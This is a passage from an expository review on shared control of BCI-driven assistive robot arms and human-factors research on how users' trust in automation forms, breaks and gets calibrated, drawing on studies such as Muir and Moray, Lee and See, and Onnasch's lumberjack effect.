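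If felt control depends partly on decoding accuracy, people with good implants should start out feeling more in control than EEG users. They might then react to a copilot more like the joystick users in Collier and colleagues' study.

### Three levels of help in a simulated kitchen

Douglas and colleagues varied machine autonomy within a BCI system. They asked 15 pairs of healthy adults to serve themselves food and drink in a simulated kitchen, with one robot each. Participants used an eye tracker and EEG, and could clench their jaw to cancel an action the decoder had misread. Each pair tried three levels of autonomy in random order, with ten minutes for each attempt.

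| Level | What the user did | Pairs that succeeded | Average completion time | Average time spent giving commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | Drove the robot and selected objects by gaze; chose actions by imagined movement | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 482.5 s | 249.5 s |
| Shared control | Selected a destination and objects by gaze; chose actions by imagined movement | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 424.8 s | 142.9 s |
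| Full automation | Chose a meal and a drink by imagined movement | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 151.1 s | 17.1 s |

Shared control and full automation both did significantly better than assisted teleoperation. The difference between the two, 80 versus 66.7 per cent, amounts to two pairs and is not statistically significant, so it poorly supports the abstract's claim that shared control was more reliable.

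The two conditions also differed in input device, not only in autonomy. Under full automation, users chose their meal through an EEG decoder that averaged 59 per cent accuracy in offline tests with two options. Under shared control, they selected objects with an eye tracker, which was much more reliable. No fully automated attempt ran out of time, so all five failures must have involved the wrong item. Letting users pick their meal by gaze might have prevented most of them. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to this particular combination of devices, not to shared control in general.

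The results for agency are weaker still. The questionnaire had separate scales for feeling in control and feeling helpless. Autonomy had a barely significant overall effect on feeling in control (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Shared control scored higher than full automation, and this difference came closest to significance (p = 0.065). Feelings of helplessness did not differ between levels. According to the paper's introduction, participants rated assisted teleoperation significantly worse for sense of agency, but the paper's results do not support this.

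Even so, the results don't fit well with the idea that users feel steadily less in control as the machine does more. Users had the most to do under assisted teleoperation, but there is no sign that they felt more in control than under shared control. If anything, they felt less in control on average. This is understandable, since 13 of 15 pairs failed and ten of them ran out of time. Some users also moved the robot's base by accident while driving by gaze, which spoiled its attempts to grasp things.

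Participants generally preferred full automation, especially for routine tasks, because it took little effort. They also wanted more feedback and a way to step in. Some may have felt slightly less that the action was their own, but found this acceptable because the meal arrived in two and a half minutes.

### Direct and shared control in augmented reality

In *Shared Robotic Arm Control Using an Augmented Reality Brain-Computer Interface* (2024), Kokorin, Zehra and colleagues used an augmented-reality headset to show five flashing markers around the hand of a real robot arm. Looking at a marker produced a recognisable EEG response and moved the arm in that direction. Eighteen healthy participants each tried to reach an object 24 times under direct control and 24 times with software steering towards the object it predicted they wanted.

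Participants succeeded in 76.6 per cent of attempts with shared control and 40.5 per cent without it. The journal version, *Semi-Autonomous Continuous Robotic Arm Control Using an Augmented Reality Brain-Computer Interface*, also reports a lower workload. Kokorin and colleagues argue that their system offers the experience of manual control while reducing the effect of decoder errors. They may be right, but success rates do not measure what users experience. The design would suit a test of users' sense of agency well, since the same people used the same BCI with and without help.

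In another headset system, the user had the final say over every action. Participants looked at an object, imagined a movement to choose what the robot should do with it, and then accepted or rejected the decoder's interpretation of that movement. *A shared robot control system* (2024) reports that 83 per cent of runs succeeded in the last phase of testing, although the decoder did little better than chance. Participants had up to 15 minutes to succeed, and fewer than half the runs would have counted as successes with a five-minute limit.

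*User Evaluation of a Shared Robot Control System* (Dillen, Omidi and colleagues, 2024) compared this system with a version that used eye tracking instead of imagined movement. The eye-tracking version succeeded every time, took less time and caused less fatigue. Participants also rated it better on 11 of 26 questions about their experience, with no significant difference on the rest. The robot did the same share of the work in both versions, so the comparison does not test the effect of machine autonomy. It does show that using a veto can be tiring when the user has to reject one misreading after another.

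### When help adds to the feeling of control

The same copilot could have opposite effects on two people. Suppose it overrides the user's command whenever it disagrees, and moves the arm as the user intended 90 per cent of the time. For someone whose BCI decodes their intention correctly 60 per cent of the time, the copilot would cut the share of unintended movements from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. For someone using a joystick that is right 98 per cent of the time, it would raise that share from 2 per cent to 10 per cent.

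If felt control depends on whether the arm does what the person meant, the BCI user should feel more in control with the copilot and the joystick user less. This would explain why ratings fell in Collier and colleagues' experiment but did not fall steadily in the kitchen experiment. It also fits the link Caspar and colleagues found between decoding accuracy and felt control. However, none of these experiments tested the explanation directly, which would require varying the accuracy of the decoder and of the copilot separately.

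Collier and colleagues cite four studies outside assistive robotics in which automation raised the sense of agency. In one, by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017), people credited themselves with improvements that came from assistance, even when they knew they were being assisted. Other studies found the opposite, including one by Berberian and colleagues (2012) in which the sense of agency was lower at higher levels of automation. Collier and colleagues caution against applying either set of results to robots, because "automation" has meant very different things in different experiments.

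Who set the machine up may also matter. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) asked participants to rate their sense of agency as users of household robots at four levels of autonomy. Ratings depended mainly on whether the robot acted autonomously and whether a third party was involved in programming or operating it. Users largely kept their sense of agency when they had programmed the robot themselves, even though it then acted alone. Apparently, people can feel responsible for an action because they planned it, even if they don't control it as it happens. A BCI user might, for example, set up a morning routine once, with a carer's help if necessary, and then start it with a single command.

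The way control passes between user and machine may also affect how much control users feel they have. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, write that systems which switch control back and forth have left users frustrated and with less sense of agency. Their system instead blends the user's and machine's commands throughout. The user's gaze sets the direction, and the speed depends on how confidently the decoder detects an imagined push. With the machine's help, able-bodied volunteers failed less often and needed less time and effort. An abrupt switch is easier to notice than a gradual blend, so some of the difference in felt control may come from hiding the machine's help, which would not give users any more actual control.

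A single scale from "manual" to "autonomous" combines several things that users may care about separately. Collier and colleagues changed who steered but kept the goal fixed. Douglas and colleagues changed who drove the robot, how the user selected objects and what happened after a failed grasp. A user might let the machine steer but want to choose which object it picks up, or let it do everything as long as they can stop it. Downey and colleagues note that users of some earlier brain-controlled arms could not intervene after selecting an object.

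### How far the results carry over

How much control users want depends on what is at stake. Participants in *Preserving Sense of Agency* wanted significantly more control in high-risk situations, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies. In the kitchen study, where the worst outcome was getting the wrong food in a simulation, participants were content to let the robot act on its own.

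Fatigue probably matters too. In Caspar and colleagues' second experiment, mental fatigue rose by about four points out of ten during the first day's task and three during the second day's. Someone who likes to steer the arm in the morning may not want to by the evening. The experiments described here lasted only one or a few sessions, so they can't show how preferences change over a day of real use.

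Differences in equipment may explain why people with impairments seemed to care more about control than healthy volunteers did. The participants with spinal cord injuries gained no satisfaction from automation, and the users of feeding robots leaned towards control, while the healthy adults in the kitchen study preferred full automation. But most of Kim and colleagues' participants used a trackball and a switch, which made manual control quite practical. The kitchen volunteers used a decoder that was often wrong, and almost anyone might want to hand over the work in those conditions.

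Healthy people do not always want full automation either. When Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for the level of help, they turned the help off completely in about 5 per cent of trials and chose close to full help in about 20 per cent. In most trials they kept the dial near the middle, where it had started. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), all 17 users, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, were able to settle on a form of assistance.

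Douglas and colleagues asked their healthy participants what a person with motor disabilities would prefer. The answers are guesses, and there is reason to expect poor ones. A volunteer can take off the EEG cap and pour their own drink. Someone with a motor disability may need the robot to get a drink without calling a carer, so they may accept a lot of automation. Or they may insist on steering because they have so few other chances to do things for themselves. Collier and colleagues warn that people with disabilities may experience agency differently, and that the study's findings do not apply directly to this group.

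The performance gains carry over better. Copilots have helped people with paralysis, including the man in the UCLA study, complete tasks they could not do alone. There is little reason to assume that he felt more in control when failing at the task alone than when completing it with a copilot.

Researchers can compare the two groups directly. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) tested eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people on everyday tasks with a robot arm, to find out which measures of performance could indicate when a user needs help. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), recruited 24 people with limited upper-limb mobility for a study of shared control, the same number as in Collier and colleagues' experiment. A group of that size could use the same BCI with and without a copilot, and rate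 separately how much they felt they had caused each movement and how much they trusted the machine.

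## How do people come to trust or distrust an automated system?

People come to trust an automated system mainly by seeing it do its job well. Whether they leave it in control also depends on how well they think they could do the job themselves. Much of the early evidence comes from volunteers who ran a simulated milk plant and could always take over by hand. Many BCI users can't take over by hand, so the findings need some adjustment before they apply to BCIs.

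### Supervisory control

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control as starting, monitoring and adjusting a process that otherwise runs automatically. It compares this to managing staff, who receive general instructions, work out the details and report back in summary. Someone supervising a computer plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors its work, steps in when necessary, and learns from the experience.

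Pilots and plant operators were the first subjects of trust research because computers took over much of their work early, and because failures in a cockpit or a nuclear plant can be disastrous. In nuclear plants of the time, emergency systems started automatically in an extreme fault, but operators had to follow up, and they handled lesser faults entirely by themselves. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and that taking over requires manual skill.

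Operators have to judge what they can safely leave to the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy argued that operators' behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whether or not that impression is correct. Operators who distrust it spend extra time checking it, and beyond some point they prefer to do the job themselves.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Computers had also removed some of the evidence that operators used to rely on. One operator recalled, "I used to listen to sounds the boiler makes", and said that the colour of the fire had shown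 what to adjust.

### Faulty pumps in a simulated milk plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, asked volunteers to run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulation and repeated the experiment with 12 students in Japan. Raw milk flowed from a vat through a heater. Milk that left the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counted as pasteurised. Cooler milk went back to the vat, and hotter milk burned and went to waste. Operators controlled the heating by hand, and could either type in the pump's flow rate or leave the pump on automatic.

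Both the pump and its display could be faulty. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested, 10 per cent too much every time, or an amount that varied randomly around the request. The display showed the true flow, a figure 10 per cent too high, or a randomly wrong one. Each student ran all nine resulting versions of the plant. After every run, they rated how much they trusted the pump, how predictable and dependable it was, and how well they expected it to cope with future conditions.

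Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored it more when they trusted it less.

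The replication supports some of this. Students who trusted the pump more also tended to leave it on automatic for longer, although the correlation was only 0.31. Faults in the pump had no clear effect on overall trust, but faults in the display lowered it, from an average of 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate to 75 when it was randomly wrong. Only nine of the 12 students reported noticing anything wrong, and a fault is unlikely to reduce the trust of someone who doesn't notice it.

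The two experiments produced different results on how trust develops. Muir had expected it to grow as it does between people in a close relationship, first from predictable behaviour, then from a sense that the other is dependable, and finally from faith. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor at every stage. That analysis used only nine students, because the other three had crashed the plant by failing to keep the vat at a safe level. The nine students' ratings of dependability and predictability also overlapped so much at some stages that the analysis could barely separate them. Neither sequence is well enough established to base a training programme on.

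Students in the replication left the pump on automatic for 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent in the original experiment. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become used to automation since the late 1980s. She also suggests that the students found manual control difficult and doubted that they could do it well.

### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

An operator who distrusts the automation may still use it if they trust themselves even less. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, examined this in four experiments with another simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee and Moray published journal articles on the work in 1992 and 1994.

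In the first experiment, operators' trust changed gradually, with the effects of a fault spread over several trials. In the second, operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Lee used these ratings in a time-series model, which predicts each trial partly from the one before. In simplified form, it is:

U_t = φU_(t−1) + k(T_t − C_t) + b + e_t

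U_t is how much the operator uses an automatic controller in trial t, T_t is their trust in it, and C_t is their confidence in manual control. b is the operator's personal leaning towards automatic or manual control, and e_t is the unexplained remainder. φ measures how strongly operators stick to what they did in the previous trial, and k measures how strongly they respond to the gap between trust and self-confidence.

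Suppose two operators both rate their trust at 6 out of 10. One rates her own skill at 8, so the gap is −2 and the model predicts that she will lean towards manual control. The other rates his at 3, so the gap is +3 and the model predicts that he will lean towards automatic control.

The model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. Trust and self-confidence may explain less than that by themselves, because the model also includes past use and personal leanings. An operator who never switches is easy to predict without knowing how much they trust the controller. In the later replication of Muir and Moray's experiment, for example, three students ran the pump only by hand and three others only on automatic. In John Lee's third experiment, operators' leanings matched their general attitudes to automation.

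Self-confidence can be as inaccurate as trust in automation. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another experiment, students were more self-confident than pilots, trusted the automation less, and gave it fewer tasks.

### Performance, process and purpose

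Lee and See argue that trust influences whether people rely on automation but does not determine it. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

In their account, people base trust on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably. Process is how the machine works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as they intended.

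People can base their trust in an automated system on information about its performance, process or purpose. Someone trying a new assistive arm might know that it has picked up the right cup nine times out of ten (performance), that it reaches for whichever object is nearest the hand (process), or that its makers intended it for uncluttered tables (purpose). A user who knows only the success rate can't tell which attempt is likely to fail, but one who also knows the method can expect trouble when a second cup stands close to the first. Lee and See report that trust based on several kinds of information tends to be more stable than trust based on one.

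New users have seen little of a machine's performance, so they have to judge it by its stated purpose and reputation. This may explain why faith came first in Muir and Moray's experiment, where operators had read a description of what the automation was for. Gossip can also affect how people respond to a machine. Lee and See cite a study in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this.

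### How failures change trust

After a temporary fault, trust falls and then recovers over time. If the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe the delay with an equation that, apart from a random term, is:

T_n = (1 − s)T_(n−1) + sE_n

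T_n is the person's trust at step n, and E_n is their current estimate of how capable the machine is. The value of s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly trust follows the estimate.

In an invented example, trust and capability both start at 90 out of 100, and s is 0.3. A fault cuts the machine's capability to 50, and the user sees this at once. Over three steps, trust falls to 78, then 70, then 64. An engineer then repairs the machine. If the user keeps it running and sees that it works, trust rises to 72, 77 and 81. But if the user has switched to manual control and can't see the improvement, their estimate stays at 50 and trust goes on falling, to 60, 57 and 55. (In the full model, an estimate without new evidence also drifts back towards the user's first impression, which this example ignores.)

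In the equation, trust rises and falls at the same rate, covering about two-thirds of the distance to its new level in three steps, so something else must make recovery slower than loss. One possible reason is that people stop using a machine they distrust and so miss the evidence that it has improved. Lee and See think this may be why trust did not recover fully in the pasteurisation experiments. They also report that trust tends to depend on a machine's worst behaviour, so one bad failure may outweigh many successes.

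Trust in an automated system can recover fully after a failure if people keep using the system. Jieun Lee describes a study of automated driving, Kraus and colleagues' *The more you know* (2019), in which trust dropped just after a system failure led the car to ask the driver to take over, then continued to rise as the car drove without errors.

Early failures have a more lasting effect on trust than later ones. Lee and See cite research in which people who started with an unreliable system still trusted and used it less after it had improved. People retained more trust when a system started out reliable and then got worse. Studies suggest that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below a certain level, but estimates of that level range from 60 to 90 per cent, depending on the system and the situation. The 70 per cent accuracy that BCI researchers once considered acceptable is within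 that range.

A small fault with unpredictable effects can damage trust more than a large but constant one. If a pump always delivers 10 per cent too much, the operator can ask for about 9 per cent less. By the same reasoning, users would probably trust a robot arm that always stops two centimetres to the left of the cup more than one that occasionally reaches for the wrong cup.

People are also less forgiving when a machine fails at something they find easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported in 2006 that such failures undermine trust in automated aids. Similarly, in a navigation study that Lee and See describe, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Drivers who know the streets can recognise a bad route and think of a better one.

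BCI copilots seem especially prone to this problem. The user can see both cups and knows which one they want, so reaching for the wrong one looks like a stupid mistake. But the error may have come from inferring the user's choice from a noisy brain signal, which is the hardest part of the software's task.

### What restores trust after a failure

A robot can be programmed to apologise for a mistake to try to regain a person's trust. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan conducted a meta-analysis of 22 studies of trust repair. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that regaining trust proved difficult and apologies did not always work. The analysis covered studies that included a condition with no attempt at repair. Without that comparison, researchers might credit an apology with a recovery that would have happened anyway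 as the robot went back to working properly.

The explanation given for a failure can affect how fully trust recovers. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants with a human or robot partner encountered a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation restored participants' views of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but the second restored only their view of its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

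Users might forgive a misread signal more easily than a deliberate override that moves a robotic arm along a safer path. That gives manufacturers a reason to describe every failure as a misreading, which would mislead users whenever the software had overridden a correct command.

Denying a failure seems a poor strategy. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial caused participants more discomfort than an apology or compensation did. People who were generally more trusting responded better to apologies, so the same message may work for one user and not another.

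None of these messages makes the next error less likely. If the fault remains, an effective apology may leave users trusting the machine more than they should. Telling them about a known fault beforehand looks more useful, since Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they already know about the fault. Users can then avoid situations where it fails, or at least watch it more closely.

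### When the user can't take over by hand

The operators in the milk plant could always run the pump themselves, but BCI users who switch off a copilot have only the decoder, which was not enough for the man with paralysis in the UCLA study. In John Lee's model, someone in his position has very little confidence in unaided control, so even modest trust in the copilot will exceed it. They will probably keep the copilot on even after several bad errors, so records of all-day use are weak evidence that a patient trusts it.

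The user's brain signal also affects how well the copilot performs. A BCI might therefore work less well when its user has slept badly, whereas a pump would not. Suppose a user rates their trust in the copilot at 8 out of 10 and their confidence in steering without it at 5. If a poor signal lowers these ratings to 5 and 2, the gap is still 3, so the model predicts that the user will not move away from the copilot, even though the whole system has become less reliable.

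Muir and Moray's finding that distrust did not spread to independent components may not hold for BCIs either. Users who can't tell what caused an error may lose trust in a good copilot because the decoder is poor, or lose confidence in themselves because the copilot chose the wrong object.

Gao and Lee distinguish between automation that people can judge at any time and automation that they can judge only while using it. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they ignore its information, but an office worker has to use a photocopier's automatic sorter to find out whether it works. Most copilots, like the sorter, can be judged only in use. But users who always have the copilot on can't tell whether their unaided control has improved. Short periods without help would show them. If the copilot also displayed what it would have chosen during those periods, users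 could judge it without handing over control.

The timing of failures may differ between types of BCI. A new EEG user may get the worst performance in the first sessions, before they have practised much. Someone with an implant may start with good control and lose it as the signals deteriorate, as happened to the woman in the Pittsburgh trial. If the findings on early reliability hold for BCIs, the EEG user may remain too sceptical after the system improves, while the implant user may keep trusting the system after it has become much less reliable.

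## What does it take for trust to match a machine's reliability?

A user can have the right overall level of trust in a machine and still rely on it at the wrong moments. Users decide at each attempt whether to rely on the machine, so they need some idea of when it is likely to fail as well as how often.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish several ways trust can fit a machine well or badly. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the machine and how capable it is. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a machine goes from almost always right to wrong one time in three, and a user's trust hardly changes, that trust has poor resolution.

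Specificity is how closely a user's trust is tied to particular functions of a machine or to its performance at particular times. With high functional specificity, a user might trust a robotic arm to find a cup but not to grip it gently. With high temporal specificity, a user's trust would fall while the EEG signal was noisy and recover once it cleared.

An invented example shows why the average is not enough. A robot arm grasps the right object 95 per cent of the time on clear tables and 60 per cent on cluttered ones, and the user meets both equally often. The user succeeds 80 per cent of the time on either when steering without help.

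| When the user relies on the robot | Success on clear tables | Success on cluttered tables | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Never | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Only on clear tables | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

A user who knows only that the robot succeeds 77.5 per cent of the time has an accurate belief about it. But because 77.5 is less than 80, the user would sensibly never use the robot, and so would miss the 7.5 points that selective use would have gained.

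Better resolution helps only if it changes what the user does. Suppose the user's own success rate is 80 per cent, and they expect the robot to succeed 79 per cent of the time on clear tables and 76 per cent on cluttered ones. The average is still right, but the user never relies on the robot because both figures are below 80. If they expected 82 and 73 per cent, the user would still badly underestimate the difference, yet would rely on the robot at exactly the right times. Trust has to fall on the correct side of the user's own success rate in each condition.

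For many BCI users that line is much lower. If the user in the example succeeded only 20 per cent of the time alone, always relying on the robot would still give 77.5 per cent, while relying on it only on clear tables would give 57.5 per cent, so the selective strategy that was best for the first user would be worse for this one. Knowing that clutter causes errors would still help this user, who could ask someone to clear the table, or watch the arm more closely and be ready to cancel.

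### Misuse and disuse

The standard names for the two kinds of mistake come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 article on how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers or managers automate a task without properly considering the effect on the people who work with the result.

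These definitions leave open how much reliance is too much. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people respond to fallible warning systems, describes an answer from Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), who define misuse as trusting automation that is less accurate than the operator and disuse as distrusting automation that is more accurate. Relying on the robot at a cluttered table is therefore misuse for the user who succeeds 80 per cent of the time alone, but reasonable for the one who succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

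To tell which customers are misusing the robot, a manufacturer would need to know both the robot's success rate and how well each customer does without help. Unaided performance changes as the user practises or an implant's signal fades. Removing the unaided mode because most customers do better with the copilot would come close to abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, since it would leave customers with good decoders worse off.

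### How closely people follow reliability

People adjust to a machine's reliability, at least when they can see the results. Schuler pooled data from earlier experiments in which an automated aid either raised an alarm or stayed silent, and the operator could follow it, ignore it or check for themselves. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of correct alarms, operators followed alarms without checking about 7 points more often. The corresponding figure for silences was about 9 points. Operators also checked more often when the aid was less accurate.

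That is fairly good resolution, but it isn't necessarily good judgement. If an alarm is right 70 per cent of the time, there is no way to check it, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to follow it every time. Following it only 70 per cent of the time would match its reliability but produce more errors. Checking is worth doing only if it doesn't take too much time from other tasks. In Schuler's own experiment, participants looked for threats in images while keeping a moving target centred. Over the session, they adjusted separately to the accuracy of alarms and of silence, and moved closer to the best strategy Schuler had calculated.

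BCI users often get the feedback that made this possible, because they see which object the arm picks up. But they may find it harder to learn which part of the system to trust. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants did not judge the aids separately, so their trust in one affected their trust in the other. This conflicts with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust did not spread between independent components of the milk plant, though the plant's pump and heater did visibly different jobs and the two aids did the same one.

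People can gain surprisingly little from even a very good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgements with advice from an aid that would have been right about 93 per cent of the time if it had no bias towards either answer. Participants using the aid did about as badly as the least efficient methods the study considered for combining two opinions. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently. The study presents this as evidence of strong disuse, meaning that people relied on the aid too little, so adding automation carries a risk of too little trust as well as too much.

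### Complacency

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the best-known experiment on overreliance. Participants in a simple flight simulation tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel, while automation monitored the system for faults and sometimes missed one. For some participants the automation's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was much worse at spotting the faults the automation missed, which the researchers called complacency.

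When monitoring was the only task, participants efficiently spotted the faults that the automation missed, whether or not its reliability varied. Someone who watches every movement of a robot arm may therefore catch most of its errors in a laboratory test. At home, the same person may be talking to a visitor while the arm fetches a drink, and the laboratory results would be a poor guide to how often they would notice a mistake.

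However, a person can miss a fault without trusting the machine too much. Someone with three tasks has to neglect something, and it makes sense to look least often at the task that automation handles well. Participants in Schuler's experiment gave up some accuracy in detecting threats so they could focus more on the tracking task. To show complacency rather than a reasonable division of attention, researchers have to establish how often the person should have looked, given how serious each kind of mistake would be.

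Trusting people do not seem to be complacent by nature. Lee and See cite a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. If so, a clinic that screened out patients with a very favourable attitude to automation might exclude some of the best monitors.

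### False alarms and misses

Two machines that make the same number of mistakes can affect their users differently. A warning system, for example, can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. Meyer, who studied how operators respond to warnings, distinguished between compliance, which means acting on an alarm, and reliance, which he used in the narrow sense of taking no action while the system is silent. If the two were independent, false alarms would only make people slower to respond to alarms, and misses would only make them check more during silence.

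Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60 per cent of the 80 trials. One of these aids caught all 40 faults but raised 32 false alarms, and the other raised none but missed 32 faults. Dixon and colleagues told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

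False alarms hurt the students' performance more than missed faults did. On a standard measure of how well people tell faults from normal readings, the students scored 3.03 without an aid, 2.61 with the aid that missed faults, and 2.04 with the one that raised false alarms. Only the false-alarm group did significantly worse than the unaided group. They could have done as well as the unaided group by ignoring the alarms, but they agreed with 35 per cent of the false ones. The students whose aid missed faults caught 95 per cent of those faults.

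The students with false alarms also tracked the ball worse than those with a perfect aid, even before any alarm had sounded. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms undermine trust in the aid when it is silent as well as when it sounds. But the students may instead have started reading the gauge early so they could judge the alarm that was almost certainly coming, since the aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. The difference in tracking between the two faulty aids was also not statistically significant.

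A copilot makes similar errors. It may reach for a cup that the user was only looking at, or fail to help when the user wants the cup. If designers require the software to be more confident before it acts, it will make fewer unwanted movements but miss more chances to help. The results for warning systems suggest erring on the side of inaction. So do the physical consequences, because an unwanted movement can spill a drink, and the user then has to cancel the movement through the decoder. But a user who can't reach the cup alone may find missed help just as bad.

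### Is 70 per cent reliable enough?

Designers often cite about 70 per cent as the reliability below which an aid is worse than none. This threshold is separate from the point at which people's trust collapses. It comes from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon, described in *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance from 16 studies. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly harmed it, and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2 in studies that tested several levels of reliability. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability, which crossed zero at 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

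Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules about which studies to include, and used the size of each effect instead of a score for its significance. Their line, based on 34 comparisons from 12 studies, was:

d = 7.11r − 4.64

Here r is the aid's reliability, from 0 to 1, and d is how much better people did with the aid than without it, in standard deviations. The line crosses zero at r = 4.64 / 7.11, or 0.65. That is close to the earlier estimate, but the confidence interval was much wider, from 0.39 to 0.72.

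The evidence for any threshold is weaker than this suggests. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. One was the published version of the experiment with the drifting ball. Rein and colleagues write that it would be impossible to calculate a crossing point without those two studies. In both, people had several tasks to do at once. In another study, participants had only a visual search to do, and an aid that was right 67 per cent of the time greatly improved their performance.

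There is also no reason for the 70 per cent threshold to be the same for a BCI. In the studies that produced it, people could see all the information they needed and could usually do the job fairly well alone. In the UCLA study's single-block test, the man with paralysis succeeded less than a third of the time with the copilot, but he never succeeded without it. The copilot was a clear improvement for him, although by the 70 per cent rule it should have been useless or worse.

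Research on warnings shows that people don't always stop using an aid once it stops being useful. According to Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people depend less on an aid as it becomes less reliable, but may keep using it after its reliability falls below about 75 per cent, even when they would do better by ignoring it.

### More automation, worse recovery

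A machine that is reliable enough to help on most days can also leave its user badly prepared for when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested it by combining 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched performance, on a scale from −1 to 1.

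The average was 0.51 when the automation worked, so more automation generally meant better results. When it failed and people had to take over, the average was −0.34. People with more automation also tended to know less about what was going on. However, the failure result came from only nine of the experiments. Five of those found worse recovery with more automation, two found no relationship, and two found the opposite relationship, though in one it was almost zero.

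The harm was most likely when a system moved beyond helping people interpret information and began choosing what to do. For an assistive arm, that is roughly the difference between highlighting the cup the user seems to want and moving towards it. Most copilots choose the action, which is the riskier role. Limiting them to suggestions would mean asking the user to confirm each choice, and people who used a veto with a poor decoder found it tiring.

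Jamieson and Skraaning disputed the effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), after testing professional operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The operators carried out test procedures with help from a computerised system at several degrees of automation. More automation did not make them significantly worse at handling faults, and their measured awareness of the situation improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

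Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, because the fault was in one of the plant's valves and the automation kept working. It would not be surprising if more help from working automation made a fault easier to manage. They also objected that the awareness measure showed whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

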